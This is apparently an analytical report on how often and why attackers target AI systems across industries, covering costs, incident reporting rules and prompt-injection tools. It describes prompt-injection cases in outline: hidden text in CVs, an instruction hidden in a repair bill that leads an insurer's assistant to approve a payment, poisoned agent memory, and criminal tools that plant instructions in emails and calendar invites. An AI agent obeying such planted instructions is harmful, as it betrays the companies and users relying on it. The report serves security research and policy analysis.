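Instructions planted on web pages for AI systems are also often reused. In the collection that Khodayari and colleagues studied, the most common template, which tells the AI to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. About 99% of the instructions told the AI to drop its current task. Most of the people who wrote them were website owners rather than criminals, but they too seem to have copied what was already available.

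*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument of this kind in AI security. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most alter a model's answer. Researchers use gradients to make the faint changes that fool image classifiers, but computing a gradient requires the model itself or a good imitation of it. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no evidence of a real attack that used gradients. They also produced the study of cropped and blurred phishing pages that NIST cites.

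In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team needed 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team was the first to submit its solution, and the winners were the last. A criminal might well prefer the third-placed team's faster method, because extra attempts are often easier to spare than extra days of work.

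That research predates the spread of AI agents, but most of the cases from 2025 and 2026 fit it. The Drift thieves used stolen tokens, the Nx attackers exploited a badly written automated check, and most job applicants who hide text in a CV hide keywords. The Bankr thief reportedly used Morse code. The face forgers are a partial exception because face-swapping depends on advanced machine learning, but they could use ready-made software without knowing anything about the bank's model.

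Attackers also need gradients less now, because a sentence of ordinary English can redirect a language model. Even so, few seem to have adopted the more advanced published techniques. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale". Google based this on a search of public web pages that did not cover social media.

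The evidence on whether real attackers use gradients is thinner than the number of papers repeating it suggests. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), for example, says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it takes this claim from Apruzzese and colleagues. A carefully computed attack would also be hard to recognise. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

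### Comparing the cases

The table compares the six groups of cases. The entries for tailoring and for the risk of being caught are rough judgements.

| Cases | Attackers | Gain | Access needed | Cost of tailoring | Can the victim undo it? | Risk of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake faces at identity checks | Fraudsters and their suppliers | Accounts, companies, signatures | A phone and stolen identity details | Low | Partly: a bank can close the account, but money may be gone | Moderate |
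| AI agents with cryptocurrency | Thieves | Tokens | A public post or a way into the controls | Moderate | Rarely | Moderate, as transfers are public |
| CVs, papers and promotions | Applicants, authors, companies | Interviews, acceptances, recommendations | Ordinary submission or a website | Very low | Usually, if someone notices | Low to moderate |
| Coding tools | Thieves, one protester | Keys to other systems | A weakness in a supplier's release process | Moderate | Partly: owners can replace keys but not recall data | Apparently low |
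| Shared services and AI access | Thieves, resellers | Credentials, records, computing time | A stolen token or an open server | Low | Partly: owners can cancel access | Apparently low |
| Medical AI | Almost entirely researchers | Publications | The scan, record or conversation | High for scans, low for chatbots | Yes, if a doctor notices in time | Low if it looks like an ordinary error |

A victim's ability to undo the damage doesn't explain why attackers choose some industries and ignore others. Companies can cancel stolen keys, but thieves still want them because they may have hours or days to use them. The risk of being caught doesn't explain the choice well either. The man who opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO went to prison, while a careful manipulation of a medical scan might never be discovered.

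The effort of tailoring an attack to its target explains more. None of the confirmed attacks in the table needed much tailoring, and the attack that needs the most, altering scans, has no confirmed criminal case. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that anyone able to alter a scan undetected could more easily alter the patient's record, with the same result. Attackers also usually know less about a model than researchers assume. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attacks that always worked with full knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time with partial knowledge. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners and found that research often assumes attackers have information they would rarely have.

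Medical chatbots don't fit this explanation, because deceiving one can take little effort. But an attacker has no obvious way to make money from it. Someone who gets a chatbot to recommend the wrong dose harms a patient but gains nothing to sell. A company that wanted its drug recommended would have a motive, so a first attack is more likely to promote a drug than to sabotage advice for profit.

These factors are hard to separate because there are only six groups of cases, and the groups where attacks take little effort to tailor also tend to offer easy access. The table includes only cases that became public, so it may understate how often attackers succeed without being noticed.

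### Motives other than money

The formula applies best to attackers who want money and can use the same method many times. Herley limits his analysis to these attackers and does not say which targets are most at risk from others.

A state that wants intelligence may care about a single system. If an attack on one system costs $20,000 to prepare and has a 5% chance of success, it is worthwhile only if success is worth more than $400,000. Few thieves could expect that much from one company's AI assistant, but an intelligence service might value access to a defence ministry's assistant far more highly. A state that wants to cause disruption would care how many people depend on an industry, not whether it could sell the data it found. Hospitals and power companies could therefore attract states even if thieves ignored their AI. The known cases don't show whether this happens, since none of those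 in the table clearly involved a state.

Job applicants are at the other extreme. Each one attacks only a few systems, usually once each, but adding hidden text to a CV takes almost no effort or money, so even a slightly better chance of an interview may seem worth it. Hiring software receives so many manipulated CVs because there are so many applicants. Multiplying one attacker's N, p and v doesn't account for the number of attackers.

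For applicants, the main downside may be the risk of being caught, which the formula leaves out. We can include it by subtracting the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss. For the generic attacker in the earlier example, a 5% chance of losing $60,000 would cancel the expected profit of $3,000. An applicant who expects to lose only one job application if caught risks much less than an author whose conference may reject all their papers.

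Attackers may also seek reputation instead of money. Allodi and colleagues count "kudos on hacker forums" as a possible form of revenue in their model. The attack on Amazon Q, apparently meant to embarrass Amazon, may be an example.

Researchers gain reputation by publishing something new, so they have reason to choose the unusual and technically difficult attacks that thieves avoid. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the cost of people's work. Raff and colleagues examined eight prominent examples that others had described as practical or real-world, and found that many lacked a malicious attacker or a plausible reason to attack. An industry such as medicine can therefore have many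 demonstrated attacks because it interests researchers, while criminals see little profit in it.

### Weak incentives or weak detection?

One objection is that the incentives are already strong, and attacks on AI only seem rare because victims fail to notice them. AI systems are vulnerable. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote of prompt injection that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". The formula also partly supports the objection, because a higher chance of success can make up for a small number of targets. The tailored attack that lost $7,500 would break even with the same 50 systems if its chance of success rose from 5% to 8%.

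Some attacks could also stay hidden for a long time. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires companies to keep certain AI logs for at least six months, and that this may be too short if someone poisons an agent's memory gradually. By the time the company noticed, the logs showing how it happened might be gone.

But some evidence doesn't depend on victims noticing an attack. Researchers who searched public web pages found very few attempts to steal data, and the decoy AI servers recorded mostly simple probing. If many criminals had developed sophisticated attacks on AI, the searches and decoys should have picked up more signs of them, although neither can reveal what arrives in private emails or bank records. Known attackers' choices also count against the objection. The Drift thieves controlled a chatbot's access to hundreds of companies and used it to look for passwords and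 keys.

The objection is strongest for fraud that leaves an ordinary-looking result, such as a verified customer, a well-ranked CV or an approved claim. Banks could test it by re-examining the selfies and videos used to open a random sample of accounts later found to be fraudulent. If many were fakes that the bank had never recorded as fakes, poor detection would explain much of why these attacks appear rare. If most of the accounts belonged to real people who had lent or sold them to criminals, that would suggest fraudsters had a cheaper option than deceiving the AI.

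## Who reports attacks on AI, and what stays hidden

Even when a company notices an attack on its AI, the public may never hear about it. Suppose a claimant hides an instruction in a repair bill, and an insurer's AI assistant follows it and approves a payment of $40,000. For this to be counted as an attack on insurance AI, someone at the insurer has to notice that the payment was wrong and find the hidden text. The insurer then has to tell somebody who will publish the case, and whoever compiles the statistics has to recognise it as an attack on AI.

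### How attacks drop out of the record

The insurer could easily stop at the first step, because an auditor who spots an inflated bill can reclaim the money without asking why the assistant approved it. The case is then treated as ordinary fraud, as cases of fake faces at banks usually are. An auditor who finds the hidden text may not know whom to tell. In a survey of 250 IT and security leaders, HiddenLayer (2026) found that 73% reported internal conflict over who was responsible for AI security controls.

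In the same survey, 31% did not know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach in the previous 12 months. In IBM's 2025 study the figure was 8%, but the organisations it covered had all already discovered a data breach, so they were probably better than most at noticing one. In HiddenLayer's survey, 53% also admitted withholding a breach report because they feared a backlash, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure.

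The 53% is hard to accept as stated, because only an organisation that has had a breach can withhold a report of one. If the figure refers to all 250 respondents, more than half of them must have had a breach. By comparison, IBM's 2026 figure for AI breaches was just over 20%. HiddenLayer may have meant 53% of those that had an AI breach, or respondents may have been thinking of older breaches unrelated to AI. Withholding is probably common, but we can't tell from the survey how common it is.

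HiddenLayer sells software that detects attacks on AI, so it benefits if companies worry about attacks they haven't noticed. Its publicity for *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) is also inconsistent, as the web page mentions more than 500 security professionals, twice the number in the press release.

The newsletter *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* was written in early 2026 by someone who tests AI systems for weaknesses and had spent a year asking people whether they would know if someone attacked their AI. The answer was almost always no, though people did describe attacks to each other in private forums. The "first" in the title refers to two internet addresses that contacted decoy AI services 80,469 times in eleven days. When the newsletter was written, the AIXBT theft and the attacks on Amazon Q and Nx had already been public for months. The author may have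 meant a narrower kind of attack, or even specialists may lose track of cases when nobody collects them in one place.

### Reporting duties by industry

Whether the insurer has to tell anyone depends on where it operates and what the attack did. Most of the relevant laws cover cybersecurity or privacy in general.

The SEC requires companies listed in the United States to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident if it is material, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. The company must disclose the incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, rather than of discovering the attack, and must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". The notice must cover the nature, scope, timing and impact of the incident, but can leave out technical details that would interfere with the company's response.

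Few of the known attacks on AI would be material to a large company. The man who opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO had to pay the bank about €13,000, too little to matter to a big bank's shareholders. Companies can also disclose smaller incidents voluntarily under a different heading, and Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends 2025 Update on Corporate Reporting Practices* finds that they increasingly do. A rise in filings could therefore come from a change in lawyers' advice. A joint petition seeks to rescind the disclosure duty altogether, and the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* collects responses to it.

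In American healthcare, the privacy law HIPAA requires organisations to report breaches of unencrypted patient data. The health department publishes those that affect 500 or more people. New York's financial regulator requires banks and insurers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but keeps the reports confidential.

A wider US rule, still pending under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), would require companies in areas such as energy, finance and health to report cyber incidents to CISA. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule, and the White House was still reviewing it in November 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The reporting deadlines for companies are settled, but according to Paubox's *The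 CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), the rule's scope is still undecided.

The European Union has separate laws for financial companies (the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA) and for other important sectors such as energy, transport and health (the NIS2 directive). Article 73 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these rules written specifically for AI. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property.

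| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Public? | Does it record that AI was attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule | An incident material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Yes | Only if the company mentions it |
| HIPAA (US health privacy) | A breach of unencrypted patient data | 60 days from discovery at most; smaller breaches can wait until after the end of the year | Yes, if it affects 500 or more people | Not required |
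| New York financial rule | Likely material harm to operations, serious ransomware, or an incident the company must report to another authority | 72 hours | No | Not required |
| CIRCIA (planned) | A qualifying incident at a critical infrastructure company | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | No | Depends on the final rule |
| DORA (EU finance) | A major IT incident | 4 hours after classing it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | No | Not required |
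| NIS2 (EU, other sectors) | A significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report about a month later | Usually not | Not required |
| Article 73 (EU AI Act) | Serious harm linked to a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No | It identifies the AI system, but not necessarily an attacker |

The $40,000 insurance claim would probably trigger none of these duties. It is too small to matter to investors or to count as a major IT incident, it exposes no patient data, and it injures nobody. A hundred similar claims at a hundred insurers could all stay below the thresholds.

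No existing rule reliably makes attacks on AI public. Financial regulators in New York and Europe may know a good deal about attacks on banks' AI, but they receive the reports in confidence. Health breaches are much more visible, but the public list would probably record a theft of records through an AI scribe as ordinary hacking, without mentioning the AI. Finance could therefore have stricter reporting duties than healthcare and still have fewer public cases.

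Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The postponed chapter of the act also contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so Article 73 may have little effect until those dates. Even afterwards, makers of medical devices will mostly report injuries under the EU's device rules. Bieringer and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines reportable incidents by the harm they cause, not by whether there was an attack. A failed attack or a theft of computing time would not qualify.

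In November 2026, CISA released a more detailed version of its form for voluntary incident reports, which gives an idea of what CIRCIA might record. Mascellino writes that the form has questions on whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and that it describes the attackers' behaviour using terms from ATT&CK, a general catalogue of attack methods. The hidden instruction in the repair bill is perhaps closest to social engineering, but the attacker deceived software instead of a person. The White House's cyber director has said that much of the work on CIRCIA went into fitting it to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). This should save companies work, but if they can reuse reports written for other regulators, anything missing from those reports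 will also be missing from CISA's data.

### Reporting weaknesses instead of attacks

The public record of vulnerabilities is much better organised than the record of attacks. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has numbered publicly disclosed software flaws so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to. Nobody has to request a number, and Bieringer and colleagues note that the system relies on voluntary, unpaid work. Flaws in AI products can get numbers too, and Pustozerova and colleagues list recent examples in GitHub Copilot and Copilot Studio.

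A CVE number works best for a flaw in a particular product that its supplier can repair, like the one that exposed LiteLLM's database. It is less suited to a language model's general tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads, because no single update removes that tendency. CVE records also name the product, not the industries that use it. An assistant that a bank built for itself would not normally get a number, because no other company has to install the fix. Even if researchers found as many flaws in banks' assistants as in programmers' tools, most of the public CVE records would be about the tools.

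Many software companies encourage outsiders to report flaws, and some pay for the reports through "bug bounties". *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined whether AI suppliers do the same, using 264 companies that the research firm Gartner lists as sellers of AI products. Of these, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

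Of the policies that did cover AI, 90% put model extraction in scope, in which someone copies a model by studying its answers, and 71% included prompt injection. Fewer covered harmful output (45%), jailbreaking (27%) or hallucination (17%). These percentages come from at most 48 companies, so a few policy changes could shift them noticeably. Because scope varies, one company might pay a researcher for reporting a prompt injection that another would reject.

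Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. They call 46 of them "proactive" because these companies explain which AI reports they want. Another 115 accept reports but don't mention AI. The remaining 103 are "restrictive", a group that includes the 96 companies without any reporting channel. Neglect appears to be a much bigger obstacle than refusal, since only about seven companies seem to have turned AI reports away while accepting others.

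Even when there is a channel for reporting attacks, suppliers may not respond. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues warned several suppliers of commercial language systems about an attack that uses invisible changes to how text is encoded, but received little response. Most of the suppliers did not fix the problem at the time.

The study left out companies that only install a chatbot on their website. This makes sense for research on AI suppliers, but it excludes most of the banks, hospitals, recruiters and shops with AI that outsiders might attack. A researcher who finds that a hospital's assistant leaks records may have to contact both the hospital and its supplier, and each could reasonably expect the other to deal with it.

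### Whether AI needs its own reporting system

Bieringer and colleagues believe that adapting existing reporting systems to AI security is "doomed to fail". One reason they give is that the OECD's common template for reporting AI incidents has 29 fields, covering such things as who was harmed and how, but none that focuses on the attacker or the attacker's ability to exploit a weakness. A report that a chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose could therefore be complete by the OECD's standard without showing whether an attacker caused the error.

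Bieringer and colleagues have different objections to ordinary cybersecurity reporting. When someone reports a flaw in public software, other people can usually inspect the faulty part. But companies tend to keep their AI models and data secret, so outsiders often can't reproduce an attack unless the owner reveals something valuable. Many weaknesses also affect more than one model. Evasion, for example, can in principle affect any model that judges inputs from outside, so it isn't obvious who is responsible for the problem or who should fix it. Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent body to oversee reports and advise the organisations affected, but they concede that nobody yet knows exactly what a report must contain for others to learn from it.

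Piao and colleagues describe, without endorsing, the reasonable reply that a leak of private data is a security failure whether the command that caused it exploited a database or a language model. On this view, existing systems already cover the result, and the mechanism is a detail. That may be enough for a bank deciding whether to warn its customers, but it is not enough for counting attacks on AI, because the mechanism distinguishes them from other attacks.

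However, counting attacks by industry wouldn't require a new reporting system. Existing forms could also ask whether the attacker deceived or misused an AI system, whether the attacker used AI as a tool, what job the victim's system did and what the attacker gained. The answers would distinguish the Indian payment thefts from an attack on a bank's assistant without revealing anything about a model. A specialised reporting system is easier to justify when the aim is to reproduce an attack and find other AI systems with the same weakness.

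Reports on incidents involving AI agents need to be longer, because an incident may involve a series of actions. Pustozerova and colleagues want these reports to cover the agent's tools and permissions, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and how much autonomy it had. They also want reports to record when one agent handed a task to another, so that investigators can trace where the attack began. If someone had planted the insurer's hidden instruction in the assistant's memory weeks earlier, for instance, a report covering only the disputed payment would leave out the attack.

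Pustozerova and colleagues present this as a starting point. They write that the purpose of such reports is still undefined, and different purposes need different evidence. A court may need proof that nobody has altered the logs, while an engineer may only need enough detail to repeat the attack. Much of this information also disappears if the company doesn't save it at the time. They cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which acknowledges that nobody can fully reconstruct an incident afterwards.

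### Whether reports help attackers

The main objection to publishing more is that attackers read reports too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* advises security teams to prepare for escalated or copycat attacks after a public filing. Two of the software cases, the attacks on Nx and on LiteLLM servers, give this some support, since both came within days of a public post or warning about the weakness. Nobody has shown that the Nx attacker saw the post, but it would not be surprising.

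Keeping attacks secret can also do harm. Most of the large Nx victims learned of their breach only when Wiz contacted them, and their stolen keys might otherwise have kept working. The Nx post and the LiteLLM warning described specific weaknesses in named software. A criminal would learn much less from a statement that an attacker used hidden text in a repair bill to manipulate an insurer's AI assistant, particularly if a regulator published it months later without naming the insurer.

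A full report on an agent carries more risk because it might contain customers' messages, passwords or a list of everything the agent can reach. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that data could leak from the reports and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. A collection of detailed reports on hundreds of companies' agents would be worth stealing. If a report on prompt injection quotes the hostile text in full, an AI tool that sorts the reports may also follow the instructions in it.

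These risks are a good reason to keep the detailed reports confidential, but not to withhold totals. The same is true of trade secrets. Verifying a weakness may require access to the model, but a yearly count of attacks by industry and type would reveal almost nothing about any company's technology.

### Sharing in private

Companies can warn each other without telling the public. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, such as FS-ISAC in finance or Health-ISAC in healthcare, whose members exchange details of attacks. MITRE also has an initiative for sharing AI incidents, which Bieringer and colleagues describe as the only one focused on AI security. If such groups work well, an industry could know a lot about attacks that never appear in a public database.

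In the United States, the legal protection for this kind of sharing is in doubt. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits when they share threat information, but Congress has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A temporary extension runs until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to continue through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

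Three dozen business groups have called for renewal of the cybersecurity information-sharing law, citing AI threats as a reason for urgency (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Renewal is stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Companies could still share information if the law expired, but their lawyers might advise them to share less. If they did, researchers would be even less likely to learn about attacks second-hand, and the public figures would not show that companies were sharing less.

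### How reporting changes which industry looks targeted

Differences in reporting can make one industry look like a more frequent target than another when it isn't. Suppose two industries run equally many AI systems and each suffers 100 attacks in a year. The first detects 80% of them and publishes half of those it detects. The second detects 20% and publishes a quarter of those. The public record would show 40 attacks on the first industry and 5 on the second.

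| | First industry | Second industry |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Detected | 80 | 20 |
| Published | 40 | 5 |

The first industry appears to suffer eight times as many attacks as the second because it detects four times as large a share of its attacks and publishes twice as large a share of those it detects. The share detected and the share published are the last two factors in the four-factor formula for public reports.

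Trends can mislead in the same way. If a new law made the second industry publish every attack it detected, its total would rise from 5 to 20 without any increase in attacks. The total would also reach 20 if the industry learned to detect 80% of attacks and still published a quarter of those it detected. Readers can't tell from the number of reports alone whether disclosure, detection or attackers' interest has increased.

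Someone who knew the two percentages could estimate the true number of attacks from the published reports. The second industry publishes 5% of its attacks (20% × 25%), so its five reports give an estimate of 100 attacks. The estimate is less precise for the industry that reports less, because chance has a proportionally larger effect on small counts. The five reports could easily have been three or eight, so a reasonable range for the true number of attacks would be about 30 to 230. For the first industry, which has 40 reports, the range would be about 70 to 140.

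Figures for the share of victims that report attacks are scarce. In the Drift theft, about 4% of potentially affected organisations are on the public list, though the share of actual victims that came forward could be higher.

Software probably resembles the first industry in the example, because attacks on it leave a lot of public evidence and many researchers look for them. Hiring may be closer to the second, since an employer that finds hidden text in a CV can simply reject the applicant. Banks are harder to place because they look closely for missing money, and so may detect a large share of successful thefts, but they report mostly to regulators, in confidence.

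A regulator could measure the detection rate directly by arranging the same harmless test attack on a sample of companies in each industry, with senior managers' consent but without warning staff. EU law already requires some large financial institutions to undergo realistic attacks by hired testers, so adding a hidden instruction for an AI assistant to those tests would be a small change. If staff who noticed the attack followed their usual procedure until told it was a test, the regulator could also see how many of the attacks would have been reported to it.

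## How targeting may change as industries adopt their own AI

Most publicly recorded attacks happened when few industries used AI products made for their own work. Banks can now buy agents that process commercial loans, and many American hospitals use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. If attackers choose targets for profit, such products could draw them to industries they have mostly ignored.

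The hypothetical tailored attack described earlier lost money. The table shows what would have to change for it to make a profit, keeping the gain at $5,000 per success and varying the other numbers.

| Situation | Reachable systems | Chance of success | Cost of preparation | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 5% | $20,000 | −$7,500 |
| More companies share a product | 200 | 5% | $20,000 | $30,000 |
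| AI makes tailoring cheap | 50 | 5% | $2,000 | $10,500 |
| Shared product, better defences | 200 | 1% | $20,000 | −$10,000 |
| Shared product, better defences, cheap tailoring | 200 | 1% | $2,000 | $8,000 |

### Many customers for one product

Banking already depends on a few suppliers. A bank's core system keeps its accounts and processes its deposits and loans, and most banks get theirs from an outside company. According to the Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank, three suppliers served more than 70% of banks surveyed in 2022, and Fiserv alone served 42%. Customers rarely leave, and 61% of the banks had used the same supplier for over ten years. Even in the fairly small group of credit unions with more than $1 billion in assets, Jack Henry had 160 customers and Fiserv 140, both well above the 80 systems at which the tailored attack breaks even.

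Those figures are for core systems, which need not include AI. Fiserv (2026) is trying to add it with agentOS, which runs AI agents inside its core and payment systems. AgentOS launched in May with four of Fiserv's own agents and nine from other companies. Only two institutions were running agents on it then, though Fiserv expected a wide release by August. PYMNTS's *Banks Add AI Agents, Keep Their 40-Year-Old Cores* (2026) describes two other companies, Sutherland and FlowX.AI, that will run agents on top of banks' existing cores. Fiserv's share of core systems may therefore overstate its future share of banks' agents.

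AI adoption is further along in clinical note-taking. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) examined 2,784 hospitals that use patient-record software from Epic, the largest US supplier. By June 2025, 1,744 of them (62.6%) had adopted an AI note-taking tool, and three products accounted for more than 80% of installations. If each hospital uses only one product, those three average over 450 hospitals each. The number of separate installations is probably lower, because the study counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter if the system had adopted a tool or was introducing one.

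Sales figures also show a concentrated market. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI scribes, by market share* cites estimates by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that Microsoft has 33% of the market, Abridge 30% and Ambience Healthcare 13%. The two sources differ on the third-largest product, perhaps because one counts installations at Epic hospitals and the other measures the whole market.

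Even if a product has many customers, reaching each one may be expensive for an attacker. A note-taking tool records what people say in the consulting room, so an outsider might have to book an appointment at each hospital. If each appointment cost $250 in fees and time, the same amount the tailored attack earns per system on average, the attack would lose money however many hospitals used the product. A lending agent would be easier to reach if it read documents that applicants submitted online, because one person could apply to many banks.

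The attacker's results also become less predictable when companies share a product. The attacker could expect about ten successes against 200 unrelated systems. If all 200 companies run the same product in the same way, the attack may work on all of them or on none. In that extreme case, the attacker has a 5% chance of making $980,000 and a 95% chance of losing $20,000. The average is still $30,000, but a criminal who can afford only one attempt will probably lose the $20,000.

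If several companies use the same AI product, an attacker who could buy or borrow it could practise on it first and drop the attack if it failed. This may be the biggest advantage of a shared product for attackers, since they can't easily practise on an agent that one bank built for itself. But the supplier can stop a successful attack for every customer with one update.

### The falling cost of tailoring

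Cheap tailoring would matter even in industries where every company runs different software. If preparation cost $2,000, an attack would break even with only eight reachable systems. The attack on 50 systems becomes profitable once preparation costs less than $12,500, so AI doesn't have to make tailoring ten times cheaper.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* argues that criminals have had to choose between attacking many people in a standard way and studying a few victims closely, and that language models let them do both. The researchers tested this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional search tool found about 300 passwords for $1.50. A language model found twice as many for $60 to $100, and could also find an affair that someone might use for blackmail. Some of the attacks were still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but the researchers expected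 prices to keep falling. One small model already outperformed the original GPT-4 on this task at a hundredth of the price.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers used language models and public social media posts to write phishing emails for particular people, at less than one cent each. These emails deceive people, so they are only an analogy for attacks on AI. Writing may also be a small part of an attack's total cost, because someone targeting an insurer still has to learn how its software handles a claim and find an account to receive the money.

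*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that gives more direct evidence that AI can tailor attacks on other AI systems. Gray Swan, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI, took 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal assistants and had its AI attacker, Shade, write an injection for each. Every injection had to go somewhere an outsider could plausibly reach. Criminals would not normally have such recordings of a bank's agent, although they could make their own if they had a copy of the product.

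Gray Swan also ran a public competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The prize money was $40,000, or less than $5 per success, though many people presumably took part for other reasons too. The participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues point out that real attackers would have to discover such details.

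Some of the successful methods worked on about half of the 41 tasks and on several families of models. This helps attackers who want to adapt one idea to many products, and they may not need to specialise.

### Criminal tools for prompt injection

Criminals have started selling prompt-injection tools to each other. *Notes from Underground*, by the email security company Proofpoint, describes tools offered on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) dates the findings to July 2026 and notes that Proofpoint had not established that the methods were widely used.

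The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. The calendar tool is the most worrying, because some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, and an AI assistant may then read it. Some of the other tools may not work. Proofpoint doubts that an AI agent would process the text in one sample PDF, a request for all the victim's spreadsheets.

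Proofpoint doesn't describe any of the tools as made for a particular industry. Sellers divide them by the kind of file or message, and the samples contain requests for things that almost any company has, such as financial data. The tools therefore make generic attacks cheaper, but not necessarily attacks designed to deceive specific systems such as a hospital's billing software.

Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more posts on criminal forums from people who want to hire AI specialists or work with them. The posts suggest that demand for AI skills is growing among criminals, but that many may still lack the skills for tailored attacks.

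### Why attackers may stay with general methods

Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works, though it calls this speculation. The Drift thieves preferred passwords and keys, which fits this view. Proofpoint also expects attacks on AI systems to increase as the number of these systems grows.

General suppliers can also give an attacker more victims than specialised ones. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that outside companies supplied a third of the AI uses at financial firms, up from 17% in 2022. The three biggest cloud providers made up 73% of all the cloud providers that firms reported, and the three biggest model providers made up 44% of the model providers. A later international survey, *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues,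 2026), found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models and that the top three cloud companies served more than 80%. An attacker who found a weakness in one of these suppliers could use it against shops and law firms as well as banks.

Better defences could make tailored attacks unprofitable, but the published tests give very different success rates:

- In Gray Swan's competition, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.
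- *LivePI* (2026) found that injections by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, while those in group chats worked on every model.
- *INFUSE* (2026) found an average success rate of 19.6%, with 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for a small Gemini model.

These rates are not directly comparable, because the tests used different attacks and agents. An attacker who can try many times may also succeed much more often than the rate per attempt suggests. But the example's fall from 5% to 1% is plausible. The rates for the two models in *INFUSE* also differ by a factor of five, so a supplier might achieve a similar improvement by changing models. A model that resists attacks can still complete fewer tasks because of them. Haiku completed 75% of its tasks normally but only 53% under attack, so an attacker who wanted to disrupt a company's work could partly succeed without taking control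 of its agent.

The group chat result suggests that companies can't rely on better models alone. *LivePI* attributes the result at least partly to how the agent handles chat messages, which the product's developer controls. If a supplier of insurance software makes a similar mistake, it exposes every insurer that uses the software.

Defences that make expensive attacks unprofitable may not deter cheaper ones. Suppose an attacker targets 200 systems, succeeds against 1% of them and earns $5,000 from each success. The attack loses $10,000 if preparation costs $20,000 but makes $8,000 if preparation costs $2,000. To make the cheaper attack unprofitable, defenders would have to push the success rate below 0.2%. Their task gets harder as companies give agents more power, because each success is then worth more.

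The effort needed to tailor an attack to an industry therefore seems to matter more than the number of customers or the quality of defences. Judging by the criminal tools now on sale, attackers will mostly keep to general methods for now. If that changes, the most likely early targets are shared products that read documents from strangers and can approve payments, such as software for insurance claims or invoices.

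### What official risk assessments measure

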